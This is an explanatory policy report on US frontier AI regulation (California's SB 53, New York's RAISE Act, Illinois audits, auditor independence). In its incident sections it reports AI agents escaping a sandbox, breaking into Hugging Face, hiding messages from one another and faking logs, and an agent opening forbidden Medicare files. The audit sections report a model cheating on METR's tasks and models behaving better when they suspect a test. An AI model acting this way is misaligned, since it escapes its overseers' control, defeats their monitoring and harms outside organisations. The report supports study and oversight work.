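Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth launch in 1986. And industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

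The tobacco comparison shows that the argument can be abused, but not that Newsom or the 17 researchers abused it. Casper and colleagues also complain that the researchers' article didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of the 17. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't list them. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the article's argument.

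Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence about AI can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because requiring developers to register models or report incidents produces the missing evidence.

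Distinguishing between the two kinds of rule removes much of the dispute, because the 17 researchers objected only to highly committal policies. They wanted a registry and incident reporting themselves, though they didn't say what regulators should do. But the distinction isn't always clear. For example, one of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures, comparing safety documents in court, could decide whether a developer has to pay damages.

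Casper and colleagues also don't say how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Suppose a company has to report its test results, and these suggest that its model might help a novice make a pathogen. They would leave the next step to policymakers, who would still have to decide how sure they need to be before imposing such a rule.

### Whom to trust

Under OpenAI's proposal in the CSET study, the company would assess its own models, invite outsiders to test them and decide on releases with a board it shared with Microsoft. OpenAI knew its models best, but nobody could make it follow the plan. It later disbanded the Superalignment team, which the plan had made responsible for aligning superintelligent systems with human intentions. Some people think competition will make companies careful anyway. *Radical Optionality* sees some merit in this argument but still considers oversight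 necessary.

*Zero Trust AI Governance* is named after a computer security practice in which a network keeps checking every user instead of assuming that some are safe. The paper proposes making companies show that they comply with the rules at every stage of development and give auditors full access to their data. This requires a lot of trust in the agencies that enforce the rules. People who distrust both the companies and the agencies tend to favour outside bodies, but an auditor that depends on a developer for access or income may not be independent.

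Narayanan and Kapoor's approach has the same problem. To build resilience, the government would have to pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many agencies, and they admit that the federal government isn't known for doing this well. They argue that it should improve, partly because the same skills would help with later technologies. But a country that can't do this work quickly may find it easier to restrict a handful of companies, even if resilience would be the better policy.

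### The California report

The fullest attempt to find common ground was the report on frontier AI that Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led it. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report on 17 June. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Arvind Narayanan, who held quite different views, but their role did not imply endorsement.

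Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, took no position on any bill. They offered eight principles based on the idea of "trust but verify", which means using the developers' expertise but having someone else check their claims. Their main recommendations were:

- Developers should publish more about their training data, safety practices, security and testing before release, and there should be better public information about how people use their models.
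- The law should protect whistleblowers, and also independent researchers who test models in good faith.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, starting with a narrow list, while users could report them voluntarily.
- Compute thresholds should not be used alone, and governments should be able to change both the numbers and the measures.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also cited ExxonMobil, whose own researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Some respondents objected that AI companies had been far more open than oil and tobacco companies. The report replied that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies,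 and that it remained to be seen whether they would keep their promises.

The evidence about frontier AI's risks was still changing. Between the draft and final versions of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

The report brought the two sides of the evidence dispute close together. Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, who had been among the 17 researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence, now recommended much the same process rules as Casper and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that people who think AI is a normal technology and people who don't can both accept transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

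But agreement in June 2025 was mostly about what developers should disclose, and the report left the harder decisions open. It doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before the state may stop its release, or who should have that power. It sets no compute threshold, doesn't precisely define a reportable incident, and doesn't settle which safety tests are trustworthy enough to use in law. It also treats the governance of open-weight models and California's capacity to regulate AI as subjects for further work.

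### What more data could settle

More data could settle most of the disagreement about techniques. Researchers can test whether a watermark survives editing, whether a company's security keeps out skilled attackers, and how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. Governments can also run a trial audit to find out whether they have enough expert staff and whether auditors get the access they need.

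The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to measure. If the chance is 1% a year, there is a 95% probability that five years will pass without one. If it is 0.1% a year, the probability is 99.5%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be little help in deciding which figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), calling it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. Data from near misses and better experiments would help, but governments will probably have to decide whether to act before good estimates are available.

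Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle whether to adopt a rule, because that also depends on values. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. On average, the rule prevents more damage than it costs if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree about a fact. But two people who agree on 0.5% might still disagree about the rule, which would then prevent $250 million of expected damage, half its cost. One might reject it for that reason, while the other might be willing to pay the full $500 million to make a mass killing less likely.

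People might also disagree about who should bear the burden of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor object that limits on model releases burden companies and law-abiding users because of what a few criminals might do. Researchers could measure how large that burden is, but this would not settle whether it is fair.

The dispute over trust involves both facts and values. Mina Narayanan and colleagues classify the view that government should have primary oversight as a value judgement that depends on whether government has the resources to do the job. People who agree that it doesn't can still disagree about whether to hire more experts or leave the decision to the companies.

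## Published safety plans and incident reports: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Both laws consist almost entirely of what Casper and colleagues call process rules. They require developers to tell the public and the state how they handle danger, but they don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

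### What SB 53 requires

The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer has to do four main things:

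- Publish a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company reviews the framework every year.
- Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
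- Send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

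Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish some basic facts about each model they release. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue could train a covered model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under the Act.

For a large developer, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Since such a company has annual revenue of at least $500 million, one violation can cost it no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments reduced that maximum, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made assessments of internal use confidential.

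The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a court finds that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

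These rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this excludes thousands of junior staff, freelancers and board members. The exclusion matters less for breaches of the Act, because SB 53 preserves an older California law that lets other employees report them. But an engineer outside the safety team has much weaker protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

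### How New York's law differs

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits.

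The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the thresholds and the definition of a critical safety incident. But a developer must report an incident much sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

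The two laws differ most in their regulators. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. These developers can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their main owners and contact people. This is a form of registration, though the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules and ask for more information than the Act lists. California's emergency office has no general power to add requirements.

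### A company that writes its own rules

Under both laws, the state specifies what the plan must cover and the company decides what to promise. Two companies could set very different limits for the same danger and both comply, as they could under the EU's Code of Practice. But European officials, unlike California's, can reject a plan as inadequate.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

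SB 53 doesn't forbid a change like this. If the pledge is part of a company's legal framework, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. But the Act sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require an official to approve it, so "our competitors won't pause" would probably be enough.

SB 53 forbids a company from ignoring a pledge while it remains in the company's framework. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has added safeguards. A model reaches that level on 1 June. If the company keeps training, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If it had dropped the promise on 31 May, it could argue that it was free to continue, and it would have until 30 June to publish the change. The text doesn't settle whether the change counts before it is published. The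 Attorney General might answer that it doesn't, since the Act requires companies to publish the framework they follow.

A company can also leave its strictest promises out of the framework the law requires and put them in a separate voluntary policy. It can then break those promises without breaching its framework. It still can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a pledge it made sincerely and later abandoned is not obviously false.

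The penalties also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to run a particular test by a particular date. The original RAISE Act tried to address this by requiring enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed its plan. A newer New York bill would go further and have the state set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". According to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), the bill was in a senate committee in May. Whoever wrote those standards would have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, a question SB 1047 left to the courts.

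### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Even a company's own promises can be hard to enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published its plan under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations. If a court agreed and counted each release once, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

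OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That answer is weak on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk.

OpenAI would have a better defence if it assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, because it would then have kept its promise to assess the models. The dispute would be about whether its release reports adequately summarised the results, as SB 53 requires. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, but the Attorney General could find out.

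Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Bonta has also announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by December 2026. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

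### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 present it as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology's development. Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a similar argument and defends the law's reliance on companies' expertise, provided the government can verify their claims.

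The Midas Project's complaint gives some support to this view. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only embarrassment. Now a small nonprofit can compare a company's published plan and report, and the state can sue over discrepancies. Published plans also let legislators see what the leading companies already do, so a later law could require the best existing practices.

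The argument about evidence is weaker for the material that companies send to the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office publishes only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027, so during the Act's first year the public had no regular way to learn how many incidents developers had reported. Because there are so few large developers, officials may also struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose it was. They can share full reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and this may influence future laws more than the published totals do. But it can do so only if companies must report the incidents that legislators most need to know about.

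### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI identified them as the likely source. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. By its account, the agents escaped through a flaw in a service that fetched software packages, then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

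In the second event, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face attack | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
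| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Only if the agent deceived OpenAI and the risk was great enough |

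Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is harder to rule out, because the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that could undermine OpenAI's monitoring.

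The law's reporting exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception doesn't apply, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A company shouldn't have to report that a model falsified its logs if it was testing for that, but falsified logs discovered during a hacking test are an unexpected finding.

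It is harder to tell whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could point to the limited damage and to the absence of safety filters that customers' versions would have had. But the agents had defeated OpenAI's containment and attacked a company that OpenAI never told them to attack, so similar behaviour by a more capable model might do far more damage. A court could reasonably decide either way. It would also need to know whether the agents faked their logs to mislead OpenAI or for some other reason, and whether their models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

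If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it to the emergency office, which means by 4 August if the count starts on 20 July. New York's deadline would have been about 23 July, had its law been in force. But the starting date is uncertain, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", and a company might say that it had seen only strange behaviour. New York's test of reasonable belief makes that harder to argue.

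In this case the public found out anyway, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI announced its role the following week. OpenAI later let outside researchers investigate, but they looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A report under SB 53 would have needed little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualified. It would have gone to the state whether or not OpenAI wanted publicity, but officials might have learned less from it than from OpenAI's own announcement.

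### The Medicare files

The Medicare incident fits the definition even less. Exposing private health records is a serious harm but not a bodily injury, and opening a forbidden file doesn't by itself deceive the developer. Even if the agent had concealed what it did from OpenAI, the state would have had to show that catastrophic risk had increased. On the known facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident in California.

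If it had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 16 August if OpenAI learned of it on 1 August, or 15 September if OpenAI learned of it on 31 August. A report on 10 September would have been on time in California only if OpenAI had learned of it on or after 26 August. The same report would have been late under New York's 72-hour rule even if OpenAI had learned of it at the very end of August, because the deadline would then have been 3 September.

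Either report would have gone to an American state office. SB 53 doesn't generally require a developer to tell the victim, or the government of the country where the harm occurred. The 24-hour rule might have required a warning to an Australian authority, but only if someone's life or health was in imminent danger.

Shorter deadlines would also not have helped during the first six weeks or more, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. As under the EU's Code, the deadline starts running only once the developer knows something about an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. A company can face a penalty for not doing the close monitoring it promises in its framework, but it also decides how much to promise.

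### Reporting near misses

Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the state would probably hear about a disaster that killed people even if the developer didn't report it. Reports of near misses are more useful to a regulator, as in aviation, and near misses are easier for a company to keep quiet.

The original RAISE Act would have covered more of these incidents. An early text from the New York State Senate defined safety incidents to include a model autonomously behaving in ways no user had requested, if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that definition. The Medicare incident might too, depending on what the agent had to do to open the files. New York replaced this definition with California's before it took effect. Wiener believes that his vetoed SB 1047, which also used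 an increased-risk standard, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

A wider definition would produce more reports, many of them about trivial incidents such as deleted spreadsheets, because AI agents often do things nobody asked for. A small office could spend all its time reading them. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, but a narrower rule could cover any case in which a developer's model enters another organisation's systems without permission. This rule would have covered both events, and it wouldn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

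OpenAI has proposed something close to this. In August it called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would directly address the problem of developers not noticing incidents. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, covers models "under training or evaluation", so it might miss an agent that a company's own staff were using for ordinary work. It would also need a matching duty to report what the monitoring finds. Ziosi likewise wants California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

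New York may be able to make such a change without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer would probably object that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition of an incident. In California, Newsom's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

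## Outside auditors and what they can verify

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own plan. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could quickly find out whether the company had assigned its models the risk tiers it promised. Judging whether the plan makes a model safe enough is a separate and much harder task.

For example, a company might promise to give outside hackers two weeks to attack a model's safeguards before each release. A compliance auditor would check the contract, the dates and the hackers' report. The company would pass if the hackers had their two weeks and it dealt with their findings as promised. Somebody assessing safety would also have to judge whether two weeks was long enough, how good the hackers were and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Because companies write their own plans, a company may pass a compliance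 audit only because its plan was weak.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state's House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law mostly follows those of California and New York but adds a requirement for an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year or face a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

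Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer to follow its published framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did, but doesn't have to judge the framework's quality.

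The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, because the Act limits the audit to "this Section" and that duty is in a different one. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations generally. An auditor would still check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, and might notice an unreported one that way. Including incident reports in the audit would have been simpler, especially after the dispute over Hugging Face.

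The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can first redact trade secrets and information that might endanger security. The state also receives a redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the company can still withhold the same kinds of information, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure.

WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained during the debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added a requirement that auditors have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts on frontier safety, and Curran became a co-sponsor. TechNet, an industry group, still worried that private auditors would have to make subjective decisions. Even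 a compliance audit requires some subjective judgment, because the auditor has to decide whether a company "substantially" kept a vague promise.

### California's register and its designated experts

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license similar bodies.

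IVOs have the expertise needed to judge safety, but SB 813 doesn't give them that job. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to hire one. In the early drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models under plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court. A later draft, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have covered audits of legal compliance and audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law defines only the first kind. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is now merely relevant evidence.

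The second law, AB 1405, regulates compliance auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register. Applicants have to describe their methods and list any certifications, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) doesn't require the agency to test whether they are competent. Auditors must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is valuable because readers could otherwise assume that an auditor who reported no problems had checked everything.

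California is regulating auditors even though its frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't yet require audits. Regulating auditors first may make sense if the state wants to avoid a rush of unqualified firms. But few people will train as auditors unless there is demand for audits, and for now much of that demand may have to come from Illinois.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

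The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what each control is intended to do, so a filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it stops half.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) reasonably asked who would audit the auditors, though her own firm sells AI assurance.

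| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | What the auditor checks | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether the company followed its framework and disclosure duties | The company, with redacted copies for the state and the public |
| California SB 813 | No | Nothing compulsory; the state designates experts in assessing risk | Whoever hires the expert |
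| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The company |
| White House accord | No, the companies promised it voluntarily | Whether the company's controls work as it intended | A committee of the company's board |

### What a thorough audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems against outside standards and the industry's best practices. The paper's 48 authors include Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about liability, though authorship doesn't imply support for every claim. Some authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became compulsory.

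Auditors would need access to the inside of the model, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, records of safety decisions, and staff they could interview. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use. To protect secrets, some members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Illinois gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit, which clearly includes documents but less clearly includes interviews or experiments on the model. The company may also restrict note-taking, which would make it harder for auditors to document their conclusions.

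Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1, the best of current practice, would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

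Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. An annual audit is a reasonable way to check whether a company kept last year's promises, but a poor way to judge the safety of current models, because a developer can release several new ones between audits. They therefore propose combining periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring in between.

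Auditors with better access still need a standard for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This would stop a company from picking an easy test, but two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same model.

### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). It used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length here means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

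The model sometimes cheated, and METR's result depended on how it scored those attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its standard method, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust.

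If a company's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under the standard method but would under the other two. Even the upper end of the standard method's confidence interval is below 50 hours, because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to treat cheating.

A compliance auditor could still reach a verdict if the framework specified the scoring method, but someone judging safety would have to decide which method makes sense. The standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score and looks less capable, even though a tendency to cheat is a reason for concern. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because a model that tricks the scoring program hasn't shown that it can do the task.

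METR had an easier job with an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with the top of the range under six hours. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for two dangers, automating AI research and spreading without human control. An imprecise test can support a pass when a model is far below the limit. But auditors will most need precision for models near the limit, and the tests may be too easy for those models.

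### Models that notice they are being tested

Auditors have to assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This alone doesn't show that the model behaved better when it noticed the test, but even a modest effect on its behavior could change an auditor's verdict.

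Suppose a model disobeys its instructions in 5% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, auditors will see it disobey in 4.9% of cases. If it suspects a test 20.6% of the time, they will see about 4.0%. If the maximum allowed rate were 4.5%, this increase in suspicion would move the model from failing to passing without making it any safer. If it suspected a test 90% of the time, the measured rate would be only 0.5%.

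The auditors could correct for this by excluding the cases that the model identified as possible tests, which would bring the figure back to 5%. They can do so only if there is visible evidence of which cases those were, for example in the model's written reasoning. This is a practical reason to give auditors access to a model's reasoning and internal workings as well as its answers.

A model may pass a safety test only because it recognises that it is being tested, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that misbehaves even though it might suspect a test has a real problem. Compliance audits mostly avoid this difficulty, because a model's awareness doesn't affect whether a company ran the tests it promised. Auditors can also examine records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, though any harm may already have happened by then.

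### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. California will consider a similar payment rule when it designates IVOs. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favorable result, but an auditor also hopes for next year's contract. There are only a few large frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one loses a large share of its possible customers.

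Companies can also shop for a lenient auditor, which works even if every auditor is honest. For example, five auditors might each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a particular serious breach. If the state assigned one at random, the company would have a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company could get preliminary opinions from all five and then hire the most favourable one, its chance would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

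Outside evaluators already depend on developers in other ways. METR disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. Readers can't tell from this disclosure whether OpenAI changed anything.

Financial auditing had similar problems. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen both fees. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress put independent directors in charge of hiring them.

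Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. AB 1405 restricts only people who move from developers to auditors. An auditor can't assign someone to examine work that person was responsible for at the developer within the past 12 months. An individual can still join a developer the day after finishing its audit, though earlier drafts banned this for 12 months.

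The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on developers. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests this could help a lot. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory than auditors the factories chose and paid, and that the factories polluted less. A state could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would work for compliance audits, where a second auditor can check the same records, but less well for safety judgements, because nobody knows the right answer.

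### Too few qualified people

When California's legislature considered AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an Assembly committee analysis. The shortage of qualified auditors is probably less serious for compliance audits, since accountants and cybersecurity firms already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Far fewer people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or whether it is hiding its abilities.

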